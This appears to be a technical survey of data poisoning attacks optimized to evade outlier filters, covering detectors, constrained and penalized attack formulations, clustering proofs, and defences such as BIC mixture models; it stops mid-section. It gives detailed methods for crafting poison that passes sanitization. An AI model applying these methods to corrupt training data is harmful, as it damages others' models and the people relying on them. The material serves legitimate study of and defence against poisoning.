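# Data poisoning optimized to evade detection: penalties, constraints and generative models

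## Training-set poisoning, filters, and what "detectable" means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes more mistakes, or makes particular mistakes the attacker has chosen. Each added or altered example is called a poisoning point, and together they are called the poison. The attackers considered here supply data but do not write the training code or run the training. Many people can do this because much training data comes from outsiders, including e-mails, product reviews, sensor readings and web pages. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that an attacker may need only a user account.

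A common defence is data sanitization, in which the defender removes training points that seem out of place and trains on the rest. A detector gives each point an outlier score and rejects points beyond some threshold. This works fairly well against attackers who care only about damage, since the most damaging points tend to lie far from the clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested several older attacks against a set of standard detectors, and none evaded them. But an attacker who expects a filter can optimize the poison both to cause damage and to pass the filter. Whether such an attack succeeds depends partly on what "detectable" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

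### What the attacker wants and knows

Researchers usually measure damage as the rise in test error, the share of fresh examples that the model gets wrong. For regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, they use the mean squared error. An indiscriminate attack raises error on ordinary data. A targeted attack aims at specific test examples, such as the attacker's own e-mails in a spam filter. A backdoor attack is a targeted attack that teaches the model to respond to a pattern, such as a bright sticker in an image. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out, the backdoor attacker also needs access to the input at test time to add the pattern.

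These aims differ greatly in how much the attacker has to change. An indiscriminate attacker who controls 1% of the data and wants to raise test error by ten points has to change the model substantially, whereas Koh and colleagues note that some targeted attackers need about 50 poisoning points to flip the prediction on one test example. Backdoors can require even less poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that succeed nearly 98% of the time after tampering with 0.1% of a dataset. The aims can also overlap. According to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), a linear regression model has so few parameters that an attack on chosen targets also changes the predictions for everything else.

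Researchers calculate the poisoning fraction, which measures how much of the training set is poison, in different ways. Koh and colleagues and Steinhardt and colleagues divide the poison by the clean data, so 3% means 30 poisoning points for every 1,000 clean ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide it by the clean and poisoned data together. The difference hardly matters at 3%, but at 30%, a level that Steinhardt and colleagues test, the poison makes up 23% of the combined set. Researchers also disagree about what fraction is plausible. Koh and colleagues stop at 3% because they argue that real attackers control little of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider much larger fractions because industrial sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many with little extra effort.

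*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-level scale for the attacker's knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge (a white-box attacker) knows everything about the defender's model. One with limited knowledge knows part of it and fills the gap with a surrogate, meaning similar data, ideally from the same source, and a stand-in model trained on them. One with zero knowledge starts with no such information. Other papers classify knowledge differently. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) calls attacks through surrogates "black-box", even though they require partial knowledge of the data or the model. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* distinguishes an attacker who has only the training data, one who also has the model and the training procedure, and one who has the test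 data as well.

For evasion, the attacker's knowledge of the detector matters most, but the white-box to black-box scale tends to obscure it. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, reserve "white-box" for attackers who also know the defence. Their "gray-box" attacker may know the model and the training data but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues put their attacker in this same position and call it limited knowledge. Koh and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure. They justify this as preparation for the worst case, since a defence that depends on secrecy is weak. Such generous assumptions suit a test of defences, but the resulting damage figures are weaker evidence of what a typical attacker could do.

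### The attack as a bilevel problem

The attacker's difficulty is that the poison acts only through the defender's training. In mathematical terms this makes the attack a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of another one. In notation close to that of Koh and colleagues, with no filter yet, it reads:

$$
\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\; A(\hat\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}})
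\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p),
\qquad |\mathcal{D}_p|=\epsilon\,|\mathcal{D}_c| .
$$

$\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean training set, $\mathcal{D}_p$ is the poison, and $\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p$ is the two pooled. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the training loss, which measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ fits the data and usually includes a term that discourages large parameters. "Arg min" gives the parameters with the smallest loss, and $\hat\theta$ is the defender's resulting model. $A$ is the attacker's payoff, typically the error of that model on the examples in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}$. The last condition is the budget, which sets the number of poisoning points to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the number of clean ones. The formula covers both indiscriminate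 attacks, where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}$ is a sample of ordinary data, and targeted attacks, where it holds the chosen victims.

To learn whether a small change to one poisoning point helped, the attacker has to work out how the defender's model would change in response. In principle, that means retraining the model at every step and for every point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist, and even when the inner problem of training the model is well behaved, the outer problem of choosing the poison generally has many local optima. Attackers therefore use approximations. Koh and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with neural networks, which is that training does not reliably reach the best parameters, so poison that works for one random initialization may fail for another.

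A filter adds two steps between the poison and the model. Write a training point as $(x,y)$, with $x$ its features and $y$ its label. Then

$$
\beta=B(\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p),\qquad
\mathcal{F}_\beta=\{(x,y): s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\},\qquad
\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L\big(\theta;\,(\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p)\cap\mathcal{F}_\beta\big).
$$

The defender first fits the detector, where $B$ is the fitting procedure and $\beta$ is what it extracts from the data, such as the average of each class. The function $s_\beta$ gives each point an outlier score, and $\tau_y$ is the threshold for class $y$. The accepted region $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ contains every point whose score is below the threshold, and the defender trains only on the data inside it (the sign $\cap$ means "the part that lies in"). Koh and colleagues set the thresholds so that the defender discards 5% of each class. The poisoned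 points now help fit the detector, are scored by it, and, if accepted, help train the model.

### How the standard detectors score a point

Koh and colleagues used the first five detectors below. Frederickson and colleagues used the last three and a simple form of the nearest-neighbour rule.

- *Distance to class centroid*, also called the L2 or sphere detector. The defender averages the features of each class and scores a point by its straight-line distance from the average of the class on its label, $\|x-\mu_y\|_2$.
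- *Slab.* The defender measures the same displacement only along the line that joins the two class averages, $|(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})^{\top}(x-\mu_y)|$. However far a point strays in other directions, its score does not change.
- *k nearest neighbours.* The score is the distance to the $k$-th closest point in the dataset, with $k=5$ in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. Frederickson and colleagues use the distance to the single nearest point.
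- *Training loss.* The defender trains a model on everything, without filtering, and scores each point by how badly that model fits it.
- *SVD residual.* Singular value decomposition finds a few directions that account for most of the data. The score is the length of the part of $x$ that those directions cannot reproduce.
- *One-class SVM.* A support vector machine normally draws a boundary between two classes. The one-class version has legitimate data only, and places a boundary as far as possible from the origin of a transformed feature space with those data on the far side; points on the near side are outliers.
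- *Isolation forest.* Many decision trees split the data until single points stand alone. Outliers come loose after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a suspicious point.
- *Local outlier factor.* The defender compares how densely the data lie around a point with how densely they lie around its neighbours. A point in much thinner surroundings than theirs is an outlier.

These rules define anomalies differently, so a point can be extreme under one and unremarkable under another. Only the centroid, slab and loss scores use the label. The others, in their usual form, depend only on the features, so changing an image's label would not change its score.

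### Four distinctions behind "detectable"

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that there is no general agreement on how to define the risk of detection. A workable definition compares two rates at a given threshold: the share of poisoning points the detector rejects and the share of clean points it rejects, which is its false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both. Poison is detectable by that detector to the extent that the first rate exceeds the second as the threshold varies. One summary is the probability that a randomly drawn poisoning point scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. A probability of 1 means perfect separation, one half means the scores do no better than chance, and anything lower means the poison looks more normal than the clean data.

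Many experiments do not report how much of the poison a detector removes. Koh and colleagues count an attack as successful if it substantially raises test error against every one of their detectors, each run separately. This measures the damage after filtering, which is what a defender cares about most, but it would not reveal that a detector had removed half of the poison if the remainder still did harm. Success against five detectors run separately also does not show how well they would work together.

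The two rates also leave open what the detector judges and what it takes as normal. Here four distinctions matter.

The definition so far concerns single points, but a defender can also test whether the set as a whole has been tampered with. Esfandiari and colleagues do this for trigger attacks. They treat a dataset as one draw from a distribution over whole sequences, and assume that the clean distribution is exchangeable, which means that shuffling the examples leaves the probabilities unchanged. From this they argue that effective poison cannot be statistically independent of the clean data, and that a polynomial-time test can detect the dependence whatever computing power the attacker has. In their experiments on a set of traffic-sign images, the test missed slightly more poison than the best earlier method (a false negative rate 1.2% higher) and raised slightly fewer false alarms. On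 the CIFAR image set it did marginally better on both counts. The formal guarantee is only that the test classifies a source better than guessing, provided the source was clean at some earlier time. Classifying a source as poisoned does not by itself identify the poisoned points, so the result is compatible with the failure of filters that judge points one by one. Detection of the set still matters to the attacker because, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe, a defender who discovers poisoning may throw away the entire training set. They also suggest that an attacker will often prefer to spread the effect over more points with smaller changes. This makes each point look more ordinary but increases the share of the set that is poison, which a test on the whole set may be able to use.

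Filters also differ in the data they learn normality from. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish fixed detectors, which the poison cannot influence, from data-dependent ones, which the defender fits to the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Their extreme fixed case is an "oracle" that uses the true class centroids. No real defender has these, but the oracle shows how much a filter's strength depends on an uncorrupted reference. They combined the centroid and slab rules and attacked a linear classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens (the MNIST-1-7 dataset), adding poison equal to 30% of the clean data. With the true centroids, test error stayed at or below 4% under every attack they tried. When the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%. Almost all the poison sat at one spot, where it pulled the estimated centroid of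 its class towards itself and so rotated the slab until the spot fell inside it. With poison at 5% or less, they could still certify that the dataset was safe, so the gap between the oracle and the data-dependent detector opens only once there is enough poison to move the centroids.

Some defenders can get closer to the fixed case by keeping a small, hand-checked trusted set and measuring distances only to that. Koh and colleagues list several drawbacks. Such a set is expensive. A defender with a large one could train on it alone, while a small one may lack unusual but legitimate points, which the filter would then reject. An attacker who gets poisoned data past the human checkers also corrupts the set used to measure distances.

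A third distinction is where the score comes from. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues contrast detectability based on the data distribution, where a defender can compute the score from the points alone, with model-based detectability, where the score reflects a point's effect on the trained model, for instance its loss or the size of its gradient. Distance to the centroid belongs to the first kind and training loss to the second. A point can be typical of the data and still fit the model poorly, or fit the model well and be atypical. A model trained on poisoned data may fit the poison closely because it was trained to, and Koh and colleagues stress that a defender therefore cannot just delete whatever has high loss. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned object-detection data, uses "model-based" differently, for defences that need full access to the attacked model and mostly try to make it more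 robust, and "data-based" for those that work from the dataset alone. A loss filter would be hard to place in that scheme, because it only needs a model that the defender trains for the purpose.

Poison can look normal to a person without looking normal to a detector, and the reverse. Clean-label attacks use images that an expert would agree are correctly labelled, often because each differs only minutely from a genuine training image. Koh and colleagues point out that such images can still be statistical outliers. Their own poison has the opposite property. In their experiments, a poisoned e-mail is a list of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person trying to read it might find it absurd even though every automatic score is normal. They accept this because they are interested in datasets too large for anyone to inspect. An attack described as "imperceptible"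 may therefore still be caught by filters, and one described as "evading detection" may be obvious to a reader.

A claim that poison is undetectable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the detector, the reference data, and whether individual points or the whole set is being judged. Three cases show how much these details matter.

### A tight cluster far from everything else

Thirty poisoning points packed closely together in a region with no clean data would be obvious to a person looking at a plot. Yet a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=5$ misses them, because each point has more than five others right beside it. The local outlier factor, with an equally small neighbourhood, should miss them too, because the surroundings of each point are as dense as those of its neighbours. Koh and colleagues explain that concentration also helps against detectors based on SVD residuals and training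 loss. A compact group can pull the leading SVD directions towards itself, which shrinks each point's residual. Training also pushes the model strongly to fit the group, since fitting one point means fitting them all, and this lowers the points' training loss. They build attacks on this idea and prove that, for certain classifiers, the attacker can concentrate the poison without reducing the damage.

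The result reverses if the defender measures distances only to a trusted clean set, because the thirty companions no longer count and the whole cluster is far from its nearest neighbours. The centroid rule also rejects the cluster if it lies far enough out and the poisoning fraction is small enough to leave the class average roughly unchanged. The cluster is also easy to see in the set as a whole, since it is a group of near-duplicates in an otherwise empty region. A defender could delete repeated points, but Koh and colleagues reply that an attacker can add a little noise so that no two are identical.

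Anomaly detectors fail here because they are suited to faults that arise independently, such as a broken sensor or a typing error. An attacker places the points jointly, so each can make the others look normal. *AutoDetect* approaches the problem differently but raises a similar doubt, warning that anomaly detection methods from industrial visual inspection may not be the best choice for finding poisoned images.

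### A typical image with the wrong label

If a clear, well-formed seven is labeled "one", detectors that use only the features give it an ordinary score, because its features are not unusual. A person who checks the label sees the error at once.

The detectors that use labels do better, by an amount that depends on the dataset. If the mislabelled seven lay exactly at the average of the sevens, its slab score would equal the squared distance between the two class averages. Ones and sevens are well separated, so this score is large and the filter rejects the point. In the IMDB collection of film reviews, where the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, Steinhardt and colleagues show that the class averages are close together compared with the spread of the reviews, so a typical favourable review labelled unfavourable can pass easily. A loss score computed from a clean model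 would flag the seven, but one computed from a model trained on many such mislabelled sevens might not.

This kind of evasion gains the attacker little, at least in the published comparisons. Steinhardt and colleagues tried an attack that copies clean points, flips their labels and keeps only those the filter accepts, and found it too weak to be useful. Koh and colleagues found that a variant using points from the test set was far less effective than their attacks that also control the features. They concluded that an attacker facing a filter seems to need control over both features and labels. A mislabelled typical image may well be hard for many filters to detect, but this is little evidence that a filter is unsafe, because such an image can do only limited damage.

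### A filter that rejects more clean points than poison

A filter that rejects more clean points than poisoning points may still separate the two well. For example, if a training set has 1,000 clean points and 30 poisoning points, a defender who always rejects the 5% of points with the highest scores rejects 52 points. Even with a perfect score, 22 of those would be clean, because there are only 30 poisoning points. If the filter catches 20 poisoning points, it also rejects 32 clean ones. It has then removed 67% of the poison at a false positive rate of 3.2%, which is good separation. The raw counts are misleading because clean points greatly outnumber poisoning points.

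A filter that catches 3.3% of the poison (one point) and rejects 5.1% of the clean data (51 points) does worse than deleting points at random, because it scores the poison as more normal than the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show such a case in a small synthetic example, in which the regression defence TRIM discards several genuine points and none of the poison. This is one reason their notion of detection risk covers more than the poison a defender finds. With some aggressive defences, the attacker also gains when the filter discards clean points.

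The defender cannot decide from the rates alone whether to use the filter, because clean points are not all equally valuable. Points near the border between two classes, or at the extremes of a regression line, can matter far more to the fit than points in the middle, and outlier scores also tend to flag them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore compare the model's error with and without the defence and call the percentage improvement the defence gain; a negative gain means that the defender would have been better off with no filter. Koh and colleagues assume in their attacks that the defender discards no clean data. They acknowledge that this favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might place poison so that the filter throws out particularly good points.

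## Constraints that keep poison inside the accepted region

An attacker who knows which points a detector accepts can search for the most damaging poison among those points alone. This makes evasion a hard constraint: a point outside the accepted region is worthless however much harm it would have done, whereas a detection penalty would let the attacker trade some risk of rejection for extra damage. Steinhardt and colleagues used a version of this formulation in 2017, with a region fixed in advance. Koh and colleagues extended it to more detectors and found stronger and faster ways of solving it. Their attacker solves

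$$
\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\; L(\hat\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
|\mathcal{D}_p|=\epsilon|\mathcal{D}_c|,\quad
\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}_\beta,\quad
\beta=B(\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p),\quad
\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c\cup\mathcal{D}_p).
$$

The condition $\mathcal{D}_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}_\beta$ puts every poisoning point inside the accepted region. If the filter also removes no clean points, the defender trains on all the data, so the last term no longer includes the filter. The attacker also maximizes the test loss instead of the test error rate, because the loss changes smoothly with the model. For a support vector machine (SVM), this is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\theta^\top x)$, which is zero for a point classified correctly with a margin of at least 1 and grows linearly as the point moves toward the wrong side and beyond.

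### Why the region moves

The defender fits the detector to data that already contain the poison, so moving a poisoned point shifts the accepted region slightly, and a point that was inside may end up outside. To handle this, Koh and colleagues first fit the detector on clean data. They then find the best poison within the accepted region, refit the detector with that poison included, and repeat the last two steps until the poison settles.

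If two classes are equal in size and the attacker places all the poison at one point in one class, poison equal to 3% of the clean data makes up 5.7% of that class and pulls the class average 5.7% of the way towards the point. If the permitted radius stays the same, the poison can then lie about 6% further from the clean average than it could if the average had not moved. Poison equal to 30% of the clean data makes up 37.5% of its class and can lie 60% further out.

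The experimental results are consistent with this. At 3% poisoning on the Enron spam dataset, refitting added only a few percentage points of test error compared with a region fixed on clean data. At 30% on MNIST-1-7, one attack raised error by 1.1 points with a fixed region and by 7.5 with refitting. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the rotation of the slab. Steinhardt and colleagues had already used this rotation to raise error far more at the same poisoning level, and Koh and colleagues could not say whether their own attack did worse because of poor tuning or a weakness of gradient methods. Since they regard 30% as unrealistic, they fixed the region on clean data for most of their later experiments.

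Alternating does not work for the training-loss detector, because a successful attack changes the model a great deal and the model determines which points have low loss. If the attacker requires the poison to have low loss under the current model at every step, the poison can hardly change the model.

### Clusters for some detectors, explicit constraints for others

Koh and colleagues loosely group detectors by how much a few points can change them. The nearest-neighbour, SVD and training-loss detectors are sensitive, and placing the poisoned points in a tight cluster is more or less enough to evade them. The points become one another's nearest neighbours, and the SVD directions and the trained model adapt to the compact group.

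Sixty copies of one point shift a class average no more than sixty scattered points with the same average position. At 3% poison the class averages barely move, and the attacker cannot shift them with one extreme point because the centroid detector would reject it. The attacker therefore has to build the centroid and slab rules into the optimization. The centroid rule confines each class to a ball, the slab rule confines it to the space between two parallel planes, and the poison has to lie where the two regions overlap.

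Clustering the poison in a few places might have forced an attacker to use more of it to do the same harm, as it would if the most damaging poison were spread widely over the accepted region.

### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, for simple classifiers, an attacker loses nothing by placing all the poison at two positions, one per class. The result applies when the defender discards every point outside a fixed region and trains a regularized two-class SVM or logistic regression on the rest. The accepted region for each class must also be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. Under these conditions, any parameters the attacker can produce with $\tilde n$ accepted points can also be produced with at most $\tilde n$ points placed this way, though the number of copies at each position may have to be fractional.

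The idea is easiest to see for the SVM. At the defender's minimum the slopes of the loss cancel out:

$$
\lambda\hat\theta+G(\mathcal{D}_c)+G(\mathcal{D}_p)=0 ,
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularization and $G$ adds up, over the points of a set, the gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell$ of the loss $\ell$ on each point. The poison enters only through $G(\mathcal{D}_p)$. Regularization makes the loss strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, and any other poison with the same sum leads to the same model. For a point that the SVM fits badly the gradient is just $-yx$; for a point it fits comfortably the gradient is zero, and the attacker can drop the point. Now replace all the badly fitted positive points by the same number of copies of their average. The sum does not change, the average is still badly fitted, and convexity guarantees that the detector accepts it. The same replacement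 works for the negative points.

For logistic regression, the gradient also depends on how well the model fits each point, so the replacement has to be a weighted average. The general theorem covers losses of the form $c(-y\theta^\top x)$, where $c$ is convex, increasing and twice differentiable, and the ratio $c''/c'$ never increases. The condition on the ratio ensures that the attacker needs no more copies than before. Koh and colleagues' argument uses the Carathéodory number of a set, which is the smallest number of its members needed to form any point in its convex hull as a weighted average. The possible gradients form two convex sets, one per class, so the number is two. For an SVM with $k$ classes, $k(k-1)$ positions suffice, which is 90 for the ten digits.

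The theorem assumes that the accepted region is fixed, but a real defender refits it to the poisoned data. Koh and colleagues reply that concentrating the poison tends to move the region in the attacker's favour. This is plausible for the sensitive detectors but is not part of the proof. The theorem also assumes that the defender reaches the exact minimum of a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

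### Three approximate solutions

The *influence attack* climbs the test loss by gradient steps. It uses an estimate of how the trained model would respond to a small movement of a poisoning point $\tilde x$, which avoids retraining for every trial:

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial\tilde x}=-\,g^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde x}.
$$

The factor on the right measures how moving the point changes the gradient it contributes to training. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change into a shift of the parameters. The vector $g$, the average gradient on the test set, converts the shift into a change in test loss. After each step the attacker moves the point to the nearest accepted position and retrains. Earlier gradient attacks did this for every poisoning point. Because of the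 theorem, Koh and colleagues do it for only two points. They also smooth the hinge loss, because its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the formula would otherwise give poor directions.

The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a minimum, has two steps. The attacker first trains on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels to get decoy parameters, a model that does badly on test data yet fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then finds two accepted points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy, so that the defender's training ends there. For an SVM and a given split of the poison between the classes, this second step is a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Decoys also resolve the difficulty with the training-loss detector, since the attacker knows roughly where the model will end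 up and can require the poison to have low loss there. The trained model need not match the decoy exactly, and aiming at a decoy too extreme to reach sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

Steinhardt and colleagues built the *min-max attack* by replacing the test loss with the loss on the whole training set, including the poison. If test data resemble training data, this loss is approximately an upper bound on the test loss, up to a factor of $1+\epsilon$, because the loss on the poison cannot be negative. The attacker then maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, which makes the problem tractable when the loss is convex. In practice, the attacker trains a model step by step and at each step adds the accepted point with the highest current loss. The same construction gave an upper bound on the damage that any attack could do while evading both the centroid and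 slab detectors.

With little poison, the original min-max attack picks points so hard to fit that the defender's model does not fit them, and the training-loss detector then removes them. Koh and colleagues required each point to also have low loss under a decoy model. On Enron, the attack without decoys reached only 10.0% error against the training-loss detector, while the attack with decoys reached 23.7% across all five detectors.

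Text needs an extra step because word counts must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues optimize with fractional counts and then round at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This preserves the average count but raises the average squared count from 0.09 to 0.3, and over thousands of words the increase can push a message outside the centroid detector's ball. Steinhardt and colleagues had allowed for this by using a smaller radius, which made their attack less damaging. Koh and colleagues instead constrain the expected squared distance after rounding, which they can write as a set of linear conditions. They also use two or three copies of each rounded message to keep the poison clustered.

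### What the attacks achieved

In these experiments, the defender trains a linear SVM and uses one of the five detectors at a time to remove 5% of each class. The poison is at most 3% of the clean data. Enron has 4,137 clean training messages, so that is about 124 poisoned ones. The filter removes more than 200 messages, so it could have removed all the poison. The table gives the lowest test error across the five detectors at 3% poison, with the accepted region fixed on clean data.

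| Attack | Enron (clean error 2.9%) | IMDB (clean error 11.9%) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes | can stop at a poor local optimum |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds | must try many splits between classes |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes | indiscriminate attacks only |

Koh and colleagues report in their abstract that error on Enron rose from 3% to 24%, which matches their min-max result. For the influence attack with refitting, they report 21% in the text and 23% in a figure caption, perhaps partly because random rounding makes the results vary. Much of the effect comes from improvements over earlier methods. An older gradient attack, adapted to keep its points inside the region, could not push Enron error beyond 10%. Flipping the labels of test examples added only about two percentage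 points of error, even though the defender used only the centroid detector.

The filters worked on some datasets. The influence attack left error on MNIST-1-7 almost unchanged, which agrees with the bounds that Steinhardt and colleagues had computed for the centroid and slab detectors at small poisoning fractions. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images represented by neural-network features, error rose from 1% to 8%. Of the five detectors, the centroid and slab detectors provided most of the protection. Without the centroid rule, nothing limits how far away the poison can lie, and without the slab rule, the influence attack raised error on MNIST-1-7 to 4% with only 1% poison. The attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors.

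Koh and colleagues speculate that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and because a straight boundary separates their classes less cleanly. Feature count cannot be the whole explanation, because Dogfish also has more features than training images and suffered much less. The min-max attack was also effective on MNIST when the task used ten digits instead of two, raising error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

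### When the attacker guesses the defender's training wrongly

All these figures are for an attacker who knows the clean data, the test set and the defender's exact training procedure. Koh and colleagues relaxed the last assumption on Enron by keeping the poison fixed and changing how the defender trained. When the defender used a tenth of the regularization the attacker expected, the error caused by the influence attack against the centroid detector fell below 10%, while the min-max attack still caused 22%. More regularization generally hurt a defender who relied on the centroid detector, because a heavily regularized model has trouble fitting both the poison and the clean data. This surprised them because regularization limits the effect of any single point, so it looks like a natural defence.

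They then had the defender either make a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which does not quite reach the minimum, or train with the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks stayed effective against four of the detectors. They lost much of their effect against the training-loss detector, because its scores come from the model that the attacker had guessed wrongly. A defender with an unusual training procedure may therefore benefit more from a loss filter than the main results suggest.

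These tests are narrower than the term "limited knowledge" might imply. The attacker still had the actual clean training and test sets, so the results do not show how the attacks would fare with surrogate data. The defender's model also stayed linear. The attacker never optimized directly against the nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors, so the failure of those detectors is some evidence that the attacks transfer, though only to detectors that clusters of poisoned points are known to evade.

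### Defences that look for clusters

The obvious defense against a clustering attack is to look for clusters. Koh and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to model the clean data in more detail and reject improbable points. Even if the defender had a perfect model of, say, a multivariate Gaussian, an attacker could choose points that are each plausible but together shift the mean a long way.

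Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, model groups of points instead. They describe each class as a mixture of several components, each a simple distribution covering part of the class, in the hope that the poison will collect in a few of them. To decide how many components to keep they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for complexity and rewards fit:

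$$
\text{BIC}=\tfrac12\,|\theta|\log|\mathcal{D}|-\log P(\mathcal{D};\theta).
$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters in the mixtures, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training points, and the last term is the log-likelihood of the data. The algorithm compares three options for each component. It can leave the component unchanged, delete it and move its points to the components that fit them next best, or keep it and move only the points that another class fits better. It makes the one change that lowers the total most and repeats until no change lowers it further. It then deletes as poison any points that ended up in a class other than the one on their label. The defender needs no trusted data and need not know which class the attacker poisoned.

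On a spam dataset with about 17,500 clean messages, Li and colleagues added 6,000 legitimate e-mails labelled as spam. The accuracy of an SVM fell from 95.2% to 75.0%. Their mixture-model defence restored it to 93.3%, removing 89% of the poison and 6.5% of the clean messages. A defence that compares each point's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours found only 58% of the poison and rejected 21% of the clean messages. With that much poison, many of a poisoned message's neighbours are poisoned too. On handwritten digits the neighbour rule did slightly better than the mixture model, but only with a well-chosen number of neighbours. In the heaviest digit attack, using three neighbours instead of ten cut the SVM's accuracy from 95% to 85%.

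The poison in these tests consists of real examples with wrong labels, added by an attacker who does not know about the defence. Koh and colleagues found this kind of poison weak against filters. The method is well suited to it, because a legitimate e-mail labelled as spam fits the legitimate class better. The poison that Koh and colleagues designed would probably be harder to remove. A dense group of near-identical points could be assigned its own component and fit it extremely well, so deleting the component would worsen the BIC score and the algorithm would keep it. A small, unusually compact component might itself be a warning sign, but Li and colleagues' rule does not check for one.

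### Poison that changes only correlations

An attacker can also satisfy a constraint exactly by construction, without searching. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, attack image-generating models. They aim to make two features appear together more or less often than they should while keeping each feature's overall frequency the same. The attacker knows the dataset but not the model or how its owner will train it.

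Suppose that in a set of 1,000 portraits, half the people smile, half wear glasses, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 pictures. The attacker edits 50 smiling people without glasses so that they wear them, and removes the glasses from 50 unsmiling people. There are now 300 pictures with both features, 300 with neither and 200 of each mixed kind. Half the people still smile and half still wear glasses, but the correlation has risen from 0 to 0.2. In general, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to the probabilities of "both" and "neither" and subtracts it from those of the two mixed cases. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift, not the poisoning fraction. A negative $\varepsilon$ lowers the correlation and can erase a real one. For continuous features, the attacker swaps values between examples, which preserves each feature's mean and variance.

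This poison passes any test that counts the examples or compares each feature's frequency with its value in clean data. Mohus and colleagues trained two image generators on poisoned sets of faces and food pictures, and report that the generated images showed the altered association while each feature's frequency stayed the same. The poisoned models' Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, was also comparable to that of clean models. That measure compares generated images with the training set, which in practice would be poisoned.

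A defender who knows how often each pair of features should occur together can detect the poison by checking the pairs. Mohus and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the computation grows too fast, but for pairs it grows only with the square of the number of features, and the 780 pairs from forty labelled features are easy to check. Their better argument is that an attacker may choose features that nobody has labelled, so the defender would not know which pairs to count. The defender also needs joint frequencies from clean data, which are harder to get than the frequency of each feature alone.

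## Adding a detection penalty to the attack objective

An attacker who suspects there is a filter, but doesn't know exactly which points it accepts, can add a detection penalty to the objective. The attacker then maximizes the damage minus a term that grows as the poison becomes easier to detect. Frederickson and colleagues did this in 2018 for a classifier that selects its own features, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did it in January 2026 for regression. The hard part is finding a penalty that an optimizer can handle and putting damage and detection risk on comparable scales.

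### Poison at the edge of an arbitrary box

The 2018 work began with an older attack. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked linear classifiers that choose their own features. The best known of these is the LASSO, which trains a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ with a charge on the sum of the absolute weights. The charge drives many weights to exactly zero, and the features whose weights survive are the selected ones. For a single poisoning point $x_c$, the attacker maximizes

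$$
\mathcal{W}(x_c)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tfrac12\big(f(\hat x_j)-\hat y_j\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .
$$

The sum covers the $m$ clean examples the attacker holds, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the weights, and $f$ is the model the defender would train on those examples plus $x_c$. The attacker therefore maximizes the defender's training objective, evaluated on the clean examples only. The attacker takes gradient steps to increase $\mathcal{W}$, retrains the model after each step, and clips every feature to a permitted range.

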